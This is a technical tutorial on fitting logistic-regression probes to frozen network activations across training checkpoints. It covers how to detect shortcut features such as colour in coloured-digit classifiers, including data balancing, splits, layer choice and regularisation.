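# Logistic-regression probes on frozen network features: testing what a network has learned across training epochs

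## What a probe on a saved network measures

A linear probe is a small classifier, usually a logistic regression, that predicts some property of a neural network's input from the numbers the network computes on the way to its output. Researchers fit probes to copies of a network saved at different points in its training and treat each probe's accuracy as evidence of what the network had learned by then. They often want to find out whether an image classifier learned the property its designers intended, such as an object's shape, or an easier one that happened to go with it, such as the object's colour.

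### Layers, checkpoints and frozen features

A neural network turns an input (the pixels of an image, say) into an output (a probability for each of ten classes) through a sequence of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and usually passes each sum through a non-linear function such as the ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. The numbers a layer produces for a given input are its activations. Training adjusts the weights in small steps. Each step computes the network's error on a small batch of labelled examples, and the optimiser then moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces that error. One pass over the whole training set is an epoch. A checkpoint is a copy of the network's weights saved during training, often at the end of an epoch.

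To probe a checkpoint, a researcher loads it, leaves its weights alone, runs a set of images through it and records the activations of one chosen layer. These recorded activations are the frozen features. Each image is now a vector h of d numbers, and it comes with a label z for whatever feature the researcher cares about, which need not be the label the network trained on. For a feature with two values, 0 and 1, the probe estimates the probability that z = 1 as

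p(h) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

where w holds one weight per activation and b is an offset. The probe answers "1" when w·h + b is positive, so it divides the space of activations with a flat boundary. Fitting the probe means choosing w and b to minimise the average cross-entropy over n labelled examples:

L(w, b) = −(1/n) Σᵢ [ zᵢ log p(hᵢ) + (1 − zᵢ) log(1 − p(hᵢ)) ]

When the probe gives the correct answer a probability of 0.99, the example adds about 0.01 to the total log loss. A probability of 0.5 adds 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6. In practice, training also penalizes large weights. For a feature with more than two values, the probe has one weight vector per value, and a softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. Researchers then report accuracy on held-out images, which they did not use to fit the probe. A feature is decodable if a probe predicts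 it on held-out data better than a stated baseline.

The network's weights stay fixed while the probe is trained. If the probe's error could also adjust them, training would reshape the activations to suit the probe, and a high score would show only that the network can learn the feature when given labels. Each checkpoint also needs its own probe. Barez, Wu and colleagues point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) that the same feature can lie along different directions at different times, so a probe from one checkpoint gets worse when applied to another. For this reason, *How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?* (2024), which follows networks over thousands of epochs, uses probes that share no weights across epochs.

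### A network trained on coloured digits

MNIST is a standard collection of greyscale images of handwritten digits. In *Learning from Failure*, Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) coloured the images so that colour alone identified the digit in 99% of the training set. On test images in which every digit appeared equally often in every colour, the trained network got 50.34% right, while the same kind of network trained without the correlation got 96.41% right. A classifier that used only colour would have scored 10%, so the first network had learned something about shape, though far less than it could have.

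The digit's shape is the intended feature, the property that defines the correct label. Colour is a shortcut, a usually simpler property that goes with the label in the training data but does not define it. Many papers call these the core feature and the spurious feature. The correlation strength, ρ, is the share of training examples in which the shortcut agrees with the label, here 0.99. When Nam and colleagues swapped the roles and trained the network to name the colour, with the digit as the correlated property, accuracy was 99.97%. They concluded that a correlated property harms accuracy only if it is easier to learn than the intended one. The order of learning is consistent with this, since the loss on images with the usual colour fell quickly towards zero, while the loss on the exceptions rose at first and began to fall only later.

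Results on other coloured-digit datasets are quite different, and they depend on how the data were constructed. In the red-and-green version that Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) built for *Invariant Risk Minimization*, ordinary training reached 87.4% accuracy on the training data and 17.1% on test images in which the link between colour and label was reversed. But a quarter of the labels had been flipped at random, so shape predicted the label at best 75% of the time, while colour predicted it 80% or 90% of the time. Relying on colour therefore gave higher accuracy on the training data. In the dataset of Nam and colleagues, shape predicted the label perfectly and colour did not, yet the network still relied heavily on colour, which is clearer evidence that a network can favour a shortcut because it is easy to learn. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports a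 milder effect, with about 92% accuracy on coloured digits against more than 98% for training on the original MNIST, and colour ahead only early in training. At ρ = 1, the data cannot show whether colour or shape is the intended rule. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) illustrates this with a toy dataset in which an object's location always matches its category, so no learner could infer from the examples that shape was what counted.

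All of these figures describe the network's outputs. A network that scores 50% may have formed no usable representation of shape, or it may have formed a good one to which its last layer gives little weight. Better training data might fix the first problem, and a new last layer might fix the second, but output accuracy doesn't show which problem the network has. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found an example of the second. They sorted the digits into five classes with five colours and trained a small network at ρ = 0.995. The network got 0% right on its worst combination of class and colour. A logistic regression that they fitted to its frozen features, using images with random colours, got 80.4% right on its own worst combination. Fitting such a classifier at every checkpoint would show at which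 epoch the intended feature became readable and whether the shortcut became readable earlier.

### Where the method comes from

Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces probing to two 2015 studies, by Köhn and by Gupta and colleagues, which trained classifiers to predict grammatical and semantic properties from word embeddings (fixed vectors representing words). Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, proposed probing for image networks at about the same time as several language researchers proposed it in their field. They attached a softmax classifier to every layer, trained it to predict the same classes as the network, and blocked its error signal from reaching the network. They compared the probes to thermometers placed at many points at once.

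Their main finding was that probe error fell with depth. On ResNet-50, a network already trained to sort the ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes, a probe on the raw pixels had an error of 0.99. The error was 0.94 after the first residual block and 0.31 after the sixteenth, rising only once in between, by one percentage point. Training directly pushes only the last layer to make the classes linearly separable, so the steady improvement through the earlier layers is a by-product.

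In the experiment closest to checkpoint probing, Alain and Bengio probed Inception v3, another ImageNet network, at four moments over two weeks of training. At first every probe had an error of 100%, and the errors fell as training went on. Some early layers produce a few million numbers per image, and one probe on such a layer would have taken up gigabytes, more than the whole network, so they kept 1,000 randomly chosen features per probe. That was a quarter of the features at a point with 4,000 of them and about 0.2% at a point with 426,320, which makes comparisons between layers rough. They conceded that no simple fair solution existed. Comparisons of one layer with itself over time are less affected, since they recommended keeping the same random subset throughout. Because they were after intuition, they told readers not to worry too much about whether each probe had reached its optimum.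 Comparing checkpoints that differ by a few points of accuracy requires a stricter check that the probes have converged.

### Four meanings of "the network has learned the feature"

Probing spread quickly between 2016 and 2019, mostly in research on language, and its users drew rather different conclusions from a good score. Belinkov lists "quality", "readability" and "extractability" among the words they used, often without a definition. At least four claims can hide behind the statement that a network has learned a feature F:

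- Presence: the activations carry information about F, in whatever form.
- Linear decodability: a linear classifier can predict F from the activations.
- Gain from training: F is more decodable now than it was before training.
- Use: F, as the network represents it, affects the network's output.

The claim that a layer contains information about the digit is weak, because the raw pixels contain at least as much. No layer can add information about the input, a fact known as the data processing inequality. Alain and Bengio compare a photograph of a lion with a hexadecimal dump of an image file. The dump contains more information, but only the photograph would alert a person to the danger in time. Similarly, in their ResNet-50 results, a probe on the raw pixels failed 99% of the time, although the network computed its answers from those same pixels.

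Probe accuracy measures linear decodability, which depends on the probe and the probing data as well as on the network and its training data. A high score on held-out data establishes that the network's features contain the probed information, but a low score does not rule this out.

A probe's accuracy alone cannot show a gain from training. In Alain and Bengio's paper, the layers of a small MNIST network cut the probe's test error from 8% to 2% before any training, so the resulting 98% accuracy might have been wrongly credited to learning. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, explain that a sufficiently large collection of random non-linear features allows a linear readout of almost any smooth property of the input. In their simulation, a random layer needed only about 100 units for a linear readout to recover the two hidden quantities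 behind each input as well as it did from a trained layer. The remedy is to run the same probe on the untrained network for comparison.

A probe's accuracy also doesn't show that the network uses the feature. Barez and colleagues note that activations can contain information left over from earlier processing that later layers never use. Belinkov describes work with Ravichander and Hovy in which they trained language models on data where every example had the same value of some linguistic property. The property could not help with the task, but probes could still learn to predict it. Only an experiment that changes the input or the activations and measures the effect on the output can show that the network uses a feature.

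### Why the probe is linear

The most powerful probe available would be the right one for testing presence, and Belinkov reports that Pimentel and colleagues argued this. Testing decodability calls for a simpler probe. A large non-linear probe can work out the shape of a digit from raw pixels, as any image classifier does, so its success would reflect its own computation more than the network's. Belinkov also cites Hewitt and Liang, who gave probes randomly assigned labels that they could only memorise. Linear probes tended to do much worse on these labels than on real ones, while the gap for non-linear probes was small.

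Convexity is another reason to use a linear probe, and it is the reason Alain and Bengio gave for leaving multi-layer probes aside. The cross-entropy of a linear probe has no local minima in which the fit could get stuck, so a difference between two checkpoints need not be due to chance in the fitting. A linear probe on the last hidden layer also has the same form as the network's output layer, so the network could make the same predictions as the probe if its output layer had different weights.

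However, a linear probe can fail to decode information that a layer contains. Take a two-class version of the coloured digits, with red as the usual colour of class 1, and a layer with two activations: a, which is 1 if the shape belongs to class 1, and c, which is 1 if the image is red. A probe can decode shape or colour perfectly. Now let the label be 1 when a and c differ, which is their exclusive-or. The score w₁a + w₂c + b must be positive at (1,0) and (0,1), so the sum of those two scores, w₁ + w₂ + 2b, must be positive. The score must also be negative at (0,0) and (1,1), but those two scores have the same sum, so no weights satisfy both conditions. If the four cases are equally frequent, logistic regression sets all its weights to zero and gives every image a probability of one half, even though a and c together determine the label.

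*Copula Representations and Error Surface Projections for the Exclusive Or Problem* (2019) gets the same constant 0.5 from ordinary linear regression, and shows that adding the product of the two inputs as a third input makes the problem linear. The formula here is a + c − 2ac, so a network that computes the product ac makes the disagreement decodable. *Compressed Computation* (2025) reports Marks's observation that directions encoding such disagreements are common in trained models. It also finds, in a toy network, that reading these directions takes much larger probe weights than reading the plain feature. A penalty on weights therefore tends to favour the plain feature.

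Some warnings about linear readouts apply less to logistic regression than to linear regression. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes two rarely active features that share a single activation, one pushing it to +1 and the other to −1. The best linear decoder explains only half the variance of either feature, however rare the features are, while a decoder with a ReLU explains nearly all of it. This limit applies to linear estimates scored by squared error. A logistic regression needs only a threshold between 0 and 1 to label the first feature correctly, except when both features are active at once.

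The exclusive-or problem has misled researchers in practice. Othello-GPT is a network trained to produce legal moves in the board game Othello. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), non-linear probes on its activations classified each square as black, white or empty with high accuracy, while linear probes did poorly, which suggested a non-linear code. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) showed that the network encodes each disc as mine or yours, relative to the player whose turn it is. Whether a disc is black is then the exclusive-or of which player is to move and whether the disc is mine or yours. Linear probes in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), which used the labels mine, yours and empty, reached 90.8% accuracy at the first layer and 99.5% at the last.

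## Preparing the probe data: labels, groups, checkpoints and layers

If the images are badly chosen, a probe can score 95% on shape using only colour information. The example below shows how to choose them well. Both the example and its results are invented.

A researcher colours the MNIST digits red or green and trains a small convolutional network to separate the digits 5 to 9 (class 1) from the digits 0 to 4 (class 0). In 95% of the 60,000 training images, the colour matches the class, red for class 1 and green for class 0, so ρ = 0.95. The researcher saves checkpoints at epochs 0 (before training), 1, 5, 20, 50 and 200. The researcher wants to know when shape becomes decodable from the 512 activations of the last hidden layer, and whether colour becomes decodable first.

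### Two labels for every image

Each probe image needs two labels, one for shape (here, the class that the digit belongs to) and one for colour. The pair of labels defines the image's group, so the example has four groups. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) uses the same scheme to compare methods of correcting shortcuts. For a watermark, the second label records whether the mark is present. A property such as object size has no natural zero, so the researchers split it into two ranges and arbitrarily gave one of them the label 1. This split gives some nearly identical objects different labels, so a probe will make mistakes near the cut-off whatever the network has learned. Leaving out images close to the cut-off avoids the problem.

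The researcher then fits two probes to the same activations, one for shape and one for colour. High accuracy on colour does not show that the network used the colour shortcut. In *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (2026), a linear probe could predict the colour of tinted clothing pictures from a network's activations even when the colours were unrelated to the labels.

### Why the groups must be equal in size

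Suppose a probe trained to predict shape uses only colour, and predicts "class 1" for every red image. The counts below are for two possible test sets of 2,000 images, one with the same correlation between shape and colour as the training data and one with groups of equal size.

| Group | Correlated test set | Balanced test set | Correct answers from colour alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Class 1, red | 950 | 500 | all |
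| Class 1, green | 50 | 500 | none |
| Class 0, green | 950 | 500 | all |
| Class 0, red | 50 | 500 | none |

The colour-only probe gets 1,900 of the 2,000 correlated images right, which is 95%. On the balanced set it gets 1,000 right, or 50%, the same as guessing. Its worst-group accuracy, meaning its lowest accuracy on any one group, is 0%.

Let a be a probe's accuracy on images whose colour agrees with their class, and c its accuracy on images whose colour conflicts with it. In data with correlation strength ρ, the probe's overall accuracy is ρa + (1 − ρ)c, so at ρ = 0.95 the conflicting images carry only a twentieth of the weight. A probe with a = 0.98 and c = 0.30 scores 94.6% on the correlated set, 64% on the balanced set and at most 30% in its worst group. A probe that classifies shape correctly 80% of the time in every group scores 80% on both sets. On the correlated set, it therefore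 scores about fifteen points below a probe that relies mostly on colour.

Balancing the classes is not enough, since both columns of the table contain 1,000 images of each class but only one reveals the colour-only probe. *Probing the Probes* (2025) likewise found that linear probes for visual concepts, fitted on equal numbers of positive and negative examples, often reached high accuracy while relying heavily on features that merely accompany the concept. When the class and the colour each have more than two values, equal groups require a lower ρ. With ten digits and ten colours, the colour should match the digit in one image out of ten.

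Balancing the fitting set keeps the probe from learning the shortcut, which a balanced test set would only reveal afterwards. When colour and shape are correlated in the fitting data, putting weight on the colour direction lowers the loss almost as much as putting it on the shape direction, so the penalty on large weights can determine which direction the probe uses. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) shows that the penalty favours directions along which the activations vary most. If the activations vary five times as much along the colour direction as along the shape direction, the probe needs a fifth of the weight on colour to move its score equally far, and the squared penalty on that weight is 1/25 as large.

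Holstege and colleagues' remedy is whitening, which removes the correlations between activations and gives every direction the same variance. On Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs where the background is the shortcut, whitening raised worst-group accuracy by 13.5 percentage points. On a language dataset where the shortcut was negation words, it made no significant difference, perhaps because that shortcut does not lie along high-variance directions. Balancing the groups works whether or not the shortcut lies along such directions, because colour alone cannot predict the shape label when exactly half of the red images belong to class 1.

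Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, describe three ways to equalise classes, which work for groups as well:

- Subsetting discards images until every group is as small as the smallest one.
- Upsampling draws images from the small groups more often.
- Upweighting multiplies the loss on images from the small groups.

In a correlated set of 2,000 images, subsetting leaves 50 per group, or 200 in all. Upweighting keeps all 2,000 and counts each exception 19 times, but the set still contains only 100 different exceptions, which a probe with 512 weights can memorise. Making or collecting more images of the rare groups is better. This is easy with coloured digits, since the researcher can paint any digit in either colour. When ρ = 1, two of the groups are empty, so new images are the only option.

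Hill and colleagues also measured the effect of balance by training networks and then refitting the last layer on held-out data, which is the same operation as fitting a probe for the task label. They varied the size of the minority groups from 5% to 100% of the size of the majority groups, separately for each stage, and kept the amount of data constant. Refitting clearly raised worst-group accuracy only when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set. An improvement after refitting is therefore mostly an effect of the new data, and a probe's score can be compared with the network's own accuracy only if the balance of both datasets is known.

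### A shortcut learned by the probe

Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) show in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* how far a correlation in the fitting data can mislead a probe. They drew handwritten digits with ten texture patterns, one for each digit class, and fitted logistic regressions to predict the digit from ten fixed representations: seven from networks trained on large image collections, two from networks with random weights, and the raw pixels. The conditions differed only in the correlation between texture and digit in the probe's fitting data.

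| Share of fitting images in which texture matches digit (ρ) | Accuracy, same correlation as in fitting | Accuracy, texture of another digit | Share of conflicting images labelled by texture |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.10 | 0.617 | 0.589 | 0.051 |
| 0.25 | 0.766 | 0.568 | 0.090 |
| 0.50 | 0.861 | 0.505 | 0.174 |
| 0.75 | 0.912 | 0.383 | 0.313 |
| 1.00 | 0.987 | 0.005 | 0.975 |

These are averages over the ten representations and five random seeds. In the last row, probe accuracy is 0.987 on matched images but 0.005 on images where texture and digit conflict. On the conflicting images, the probes predict the digit associated with the texture 97.5% of the time.

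The probes in that row learned the shortcut from their own fitting data. The networks were the same as in the first row, where probes on the same frozen features got 58.9% of the conflicting images right, so the row doesn't show that the networks had learned texture and ignored shape. Park and colleagues draw the same distinction, and treat the result as a measure of how easily a shortcut classifier can be fitted to a representation. It gives little information about how the networks were trained or which features they tend to rely on. The figures show that texture was easy to decode from these representations, and that a fair amount of shape was decodable too.

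The order of the conditions stayed the same when the strength of the penalty changed by a factor of 1,000. It also held for photographs: with textures laid over CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories, accuracy on conflicting images fell from 0.569 to 0.114 as ρ rose from 0.10 to 1. The photographs also show why accuracy on matched images is a poor guide. For one vision transformer, a probe fitted at ρ = 0.50 scored 0.894 on matched images and 0.725 on conflicting images. Another probe, fitted on degraded images at ρ = 1, scored 0.891 on matched images but 0.037 on conflicting images.

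### Splits and sampling error

A probe needs separate sets of images for fitting, choosing the penalty and final testing, none of them used to train the network. Uselis and Oh (2025) use this four-part split in *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD Generalization* (OOD means out-of-distribution, or unlike the training data). In the running example, the researcher can draw on MNIST's 10,000 test images, which the network never saw, using 4,000 to fit the probes, 2,000 to choose the penalty and 2,000 to test, with the four groups equal in each part. If the same handwritten digit appears in both red and green, both versions belong in the same part. Otherwise the probe can recognise a particular digit that it was fitted on in another colour.

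Probing with images from the network's own training set is risky because the network may have memorised some of them. Its activations would then separate the classes more cleanly on those images than on new ones, which would inflate the probe's accuracy. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023) compared refitting the last layer on held-out data with refitting it on data the network had already seen, and found that the best worst-group accuracy required held-out data. The difference may not always be large. Hill and colleagues tested four standard benchmarks for neural collapse, a state in which the activations of all training images in a class shrink towards a single point. They did not find it within the usual length of training, or even three times that length, and the spreads of activations on training and held-out images stayed within a factor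 of ten of each other. A small network that trains for 200 epochs on digits may well come closer to collapse than those networks did, so it is still worth keeping the probe data separate from the network's training data.

A stricter test holds out whole combinations of features. The shape probe might work on both colours only because it has seen both, with one set of weights that suits red digits and another that suits green ones. Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026), in *Do vision models know that three is three?*, found such divided representations in many of the 46 image networks they studied. They tested whether the change from "two" to "three" moves a network's activations in the same direction for handwritten digits, raised fingers, dots and spheres. For each kind of image, they paired every "two" with a similar "three", averaged the differences to get a direction, and checked whether other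 pairs lined up with it better than random pairs did. Within one kind of image, they always did. Across kinds, the test succeeded in 46.9% of cases. For the change from dry to wet objects it succeeded in 18.3%, and for ancient to modern in 81.7%.

Red and green digits resemble each other far more than digits and fingers do, so a smaller gap is likely in the running example, but the check is quick to run. The researcher can fit the shape probe on red images only and test it on green ones, then do the reverse. Leaving out just one of the four groups does not work. Without the green images of class 1, for example, every green image in the fitting set belongs to class 0, and colour predicts shape again. With ten colours, the probe could train on eight and be tested on the other two. If accuracy drops, the direction w may be wrong for the new colour, or the colour may have shifted every score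 by a constant, so that the probe ranks the images correctly but puts too many on one side of zero. Refitting only the offset b on a few images of the new colour distinguishes these cases.

Every checkpoint should use the same split, because measured accuracy depends partly on which images are in the test set. An accuracy p measured on m test images has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/m). In the running example, an accuracy of 80% on a single group of 500 images has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/500) = 0.018, or 1.8 percentage points. For all 2,000 test images together, it is 0.9 points. A group of 40 images would have a standard error of 6.3 points, which is too large to follow a gradual change.

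Suppose the shape probe gets 80% of 500 images right at epoch 20 and 83% at epoch 50. If each checkpoint were tested on a different random sample, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.5 points, and a rise of 3 points could easily be chance. If both are tested on the same 500 images, the difference depends only on the images that the probe got right at one checkpoint and wrong at the other. If 25 images went from wrong to right and 10 from right to wrong, the standard error is √(35 − 15²/500)/500, or about 1.2 points, and the same rise is much better supported. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no results, uses these two counts.

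Worst-group accuracy tends to come out too low because it is the lowest of several noisy measurements. If a probe's true accuracy were 80% in all four groups, with 500 test images in each, the lowest of the four measured values would average about 78%. Reporting all four values avoids this problem. None of these formulas covers the variation between training runs. Showing how such networks usually learn, rather than how this one did, requires training several networks from different random seeds and fitting probes to each.

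### Which checkpoints to save

The series should start with step 0, so that the untrained network is there for comparison. After that, the checkpoints should be closest together at the beginning. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) gives a theoretical reason, derived for a model with one subnetwork for each feature. Write β_s for the strength of the shortcut in the input and β_c for the strength of the intended feature. The shortcut's subnetwork learns faster at the start of training if

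β_s(2ρ − 1) > β_c

At ρ = 0.95 the factor 2ρ − 1 is 0.9, so the shortcut needs to be only about 11% stronger than the intended feature. At ρ = 0.5 the factor is zero, so the condition cannot hold.

Networks can also change quickly during training. Park and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 photographs with uninformative textures, then continued training on photographs in which texture always identified the category. They tested the networks after 0, 1, 3, 6, 12, 24 and 48 epochs of this second stage. Accuracy on conflicting images fell from 0.305 at the start to 0.047 after one epoch and zero after 48. The share of images that the networks classified by texture rose from 0.068 to 0.827 in the first epoch. The first and last checkpoints alone would not have shown that most of the change happened so early.

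The schedule in the running example (0, 1, 5, 20, 50, 200) roughly follows this advice, since each gap is longer than the one before, but it may still not be fine enough. If a probe first passes its threshold at the epoch-20 checkpoint, the change happened some time after epoch 5, and no analysis of the saved files can narrow that down. If colour and shape both pass at epoch 1, their order is unknown. With batches of 100 images, an epoch lasts 600 steps, and extra checkpoints within the first epoch, at steps 10, 30, 100 and 300, would take little disk space for a small network. A researcher can save many checkpoints, probe a few, and later return to the interval where the accuracy changed.

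### Recording the activations

The researcher should extract features with the network in evaluation mode, because dropout and batch normalisation work differently during training. Dropout sets a random selection of activations to zero during training, so the same image would produce different features each time. Evaluation mode turns dropout off. Batch normalisation rescales each activation using its mean and variance, which come from the current batch during training and from stored running averages in evaluation mode. With batch statistics, an image's features depend on the other images in its batch. If the researcher processed the red digits first and the green ones later, the normalisation would subtract much of the difference between red and green, and colour would seem to be missing from the network. Any random image changes used in training, such as cropping and flipping, should also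 be off.

In common software, the stored averages start as placeholders, a mean of zero and a variance of one, and lag behind the true values for the first few dozen training steps. In evaluation mode, the untrained network (step 0) therefore produces features on a different scale from those it computes in its first training step. Passing some training images through the untrained network first, without changing any weights, updates the averages and makes its features comparable with those of later checkpoints.

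The last hidden layer of the running example gives 512 numbers per image, which a logistic regression handles easily. Earlier convolutional layers produce a grid of numbers for each of many filters. In the ResNet-18 that Uselis and Oh probed on CIFAR-10 images, the fifth of eight layers had 8,192 outputs and the last had 512. There are several ways to deal with such a layer:

- Average pooling replaces each filter's grid with its mean. It gives a short vector but discards positions, and so might keep the colour of a digit while losing much of its shape.
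- Flattening keeps every number, at the price of a larger fit and more room for the probe to memorise its examples.
- Principal component analysis (PCA) keeps the directions with the greatest variance. The directions must come from the fitting images alone, and the method can throw away a feature that is decodable but varies little.
- A fixed random subset, as in Alain and Bengio's experiments, has no preference for high variance but drops information blindly.

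Pooling could therefore be the reason a probe on an early layer detects shape only late in training. Comparing pooled with flattened features at one or two checkpoints is enough to find out. The choice between pooling and flattening has to be the same at every checkpoint.

### Which layer to probe

Most probing for shortcuts uses the last hidden layer, because the network's output depends directly on it. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (Tsoy and Konstantinov, 2025) estimates how much of the intended feature is lost before that point. Tsoy and Konstantinov divided four kinds of image network into six blocks each, with the final linear layer as the sixth, and trained them on images with and without a shortcut. In one dataset, the shortcut was a small digit blended into the corner of CIFAR-10 photographs, and the digit matched the category in almost every image. A ResNet-18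 trained on these photographs misclassified 25.3% of test images in which the digit was uninformative, compared with 4.3% for the same network trained without the shortcut.

To find where the added error arose, Tsoy and Konstantinov trained the first few blocks on the shortcut data and the remaining blocks, attached to them, on clean data. Training only the final linear layer on clean data removed 76% of the added error in the ResNet-18, and 67% to 88% across three datasets and four architectures. So most of the information about the intended feature was still in the last hidden layer, as it was in the coloured-digit network of Kirichenko and colleagues. The remaining 12% to 33% of the added error arose in earlier layers, mostly in the block just before the final layer. Tsoy and Konstantinov trained their final layers alongside the rest of the network, so a probe fitted afterwards may not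 give exactly the same numbers.

Different shortcuts entered the network at different depths. The second to fourth blocks were mainly responsible for making later layers rely on the digit in the corner. For a correlation between hair colour and gender in photographs of celebrities, the fifth block contributed 59% to 65% of the effect. No single block accounted for the whole effect in any network. *SpurAudio* (2026), a benchmark for sound classification in which background noise is the shortcut, shows a similar spread. In one of its networks, classifiers at every layer, including the first, did 5 to 10 points worse when the usual backgrounds changed.

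What the last layer lacks, an earlier one may have. Uselis and Oh fitted linear classifiers at each layer of publicly available networks and compared the best earlier layer with the last hidden layer. When they fitted the classifiers on the network's own correlated training data, the differences in worst-group accuracy were large:

| Dataset | Last hidden layer | Best earlier layer |
| --- | --- | --- |
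| Waterbirds | 79.4% | 87.1% |
| CelebA (celebrity faces) | 56.0% | 82.0% |
| MultiCelebA (faces with several shortcuts) | 20.8% | 46.0% |

Part of this advantage came from fitting the probes on correlated data. On group-balanced data, the last hidden layer of the Waterbirds network reached 93.9% and the layer before it 94.0%. The last layer contained nearly all the information, but a probe fitted on correlated data did not recover it. On a version of coloured digits with noisy labels, like that of Arjovsky and colleagues, an earlier layer of a ResNet still beat the last one by 16.8 points when the probes were fitted on data without the training correlation. In a vision transformer the difference was only 1.1 points. Uselis and Oh chose the best layer by its test accuracy in this comparison, which slightly favours the earlier layers, but choosing among so few layers could hardly produce a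 gap of 16.8 points.

Earlier layers are also wider, which could give their probes an unfair advantage. Uselis and Oh checked this on CIFAR-10 images with added noise and blur by using PCA to reduce every layer's features to 512 dimensions. The sixth layer's accuracy fell from 75.3% to 74.6%, still well above the last layer's 69.9%. But on data like the training set, the last layer almost always had the best accuracy or close to it. An experimenter who picks the layer by ordinary validation accuracy will therefore tend to pick the last one, even where an earlier layer has kept more of the intended feature.

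In transformers, the probe's position within a layer also affects its accuracy. In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) ran more than 144,000 probes on image and language models. For images, the best place to probe was usually inside the feedforward part of a layer, just after its non-linear function. Moving the probe there from the output of the final layer, where it is usually placed, raised average accuracy by between 0.4 and 2.3 points in the four model families for which they give detailed results. The vectors at that point are generally longer, which may explain some of the gain. A shift of two points is as large as some differences between checkpoints, so the probe has to stay at exactly the same location over the whole series.

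For the running example, it makes sense to probe the 512-unit layer and two earlier layers at all six checkpoints, because the last hidden layer's accuracy alone can't show whether earlier layers represent shape better. Suppose the shape probe reaches 65% on the last hidden layer at epoch 200. If an earlier layer gives 90%, and gave much less before training, then the network learned to represent shape and lost most of it on the way to the output. If the earlier layers also give about 65%, the network probably never made shape linearly decodable at any of the probed depths.

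## Choosing the regularisation

Each probe needs a penalty on large weights, and the researcher has to choose its strength, which can affect the probe's accuracy. If the activations grow or shrink during training, the same strength has a different effect at each checkpoint.

### The penalised objective

The penalty adds a term to the average cross-entropy L(w, b) that grows with the weights. With an L2 penalty, fitting the probe means minimising

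L(w, b) + (λ/2) Σⱼ wⱼ²

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The offset b usually stays outside the penalty.

Many researchers fit their probes with scikit-learn's *LogisticRegression*, part of a free Python library for machine learning. It uses a setting C in place of λ and minimises

C Σᵢ ℓᵢ + ½ Σⱼ wⱼ²

where ℓᵢ is the cross-entropy of example i. Dividing this by nC does not move the minimum, and turns the first term into L(w, b) and the second into (1/(2nC)) Σⱼ wⱼ². The two objectives therefore agree when λ = 1/(nC). A large C means a weak penalty.

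The same C therefore gives a weaker penalty on a larger dataset. With the 4,000 fitting images of the running example, C = 1 corresponds to λ = 0.00025. With 200 images it corresponds to λ = 0.005, twenty times stronger. This has a statistical justification. Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2021) note in *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias* that an L2 penalty amounts to a prior assumption that the weights follow a Gaussian distribution. The variance of that distribution is C, and a prior assumption should count for less as data accumulate. But if a probe fitted on 200 images is compared with one fitted on 4,000 at the same C, the two differ in both the amount of data and the strength of the penalty.

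Weighting the examples has a similar effect. For instance, upweighting the 100 exceptions in the correlated set raises the total weight from 2,000 to 3,800, so the penalty becomes about half as strong relative to the loss. Rescaling the weights to average 1 avoids this. The "balanced" option in scikit-learn does this, but it balances only the classes that the probe predicts. To balance groups, the researcher has to supply a weight for each image.

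The main alternative to L2 is the L1 penalty, λ Σⱼ |wⱼ|. The L2 penalty pulls each weight towards zero in proportion to its size, so the pull on small weights is weak and they rarely reach zero. The L1 penalty pulls equally hard on weights of any size and sets many of them to exactly zero. The penalties also differ when two activations are identical. If the probe needs a total weight of 1 on the pair, the sum of squares is 0.5 when the weight is split equally and 1 when it is all on one activation, so L2 splits it equally. The L1 sum is 1 in both cases, so the split is arbitrary.

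Scikit-learn's logistic regression uses an L2 penalty with C = 1 by default. Setting C to infinity removes the penalty. An L1 penalty requires the "liblinear" or "saga" solver, and liblinear also penalises the offset.

### Why 512 activations need a penalty

A probe with many weights can fit labels that have nothing to do with its features. In 1965, Thomas Cover counted how many ways of labelling n points with two classes a linear classifier can reproduce without error. Take n points with d features each, in general position, which here means that no d of them lie on a common flat surface through the origin. The number of labellings that some boundary through the origin separates is

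2 × [ (n−1 choose 0) + (n−1 choose 1) + … + (n−1 choose d−1) ]

The share of the 2ⁿ labellings that is separable equals the probability that n − 1 tosses of a fair coin give fewer than d heads. If n is at most d, there are too few tosses to give d heads, so every labelling is separable. If n = 2d, there are 2d − 1 tosses, and by symmetry half the labellings are separable.

A probe's offset counts as one more feature, since it is a weight on a constant input. The last hidden layer of the running example therefore has d = 513, and the share of separable labellings falls from nearly all to nearly none within a narrow range of n:

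| Number of fitting images | Share of all labellings that a probe on 512 activations can fit perfectly |
| --- | --- |
| 500 | 100% |
| 950 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 79% |
| 1,026 | 50% |
| 1,100 | 1% |
| 4,000 | practically none |

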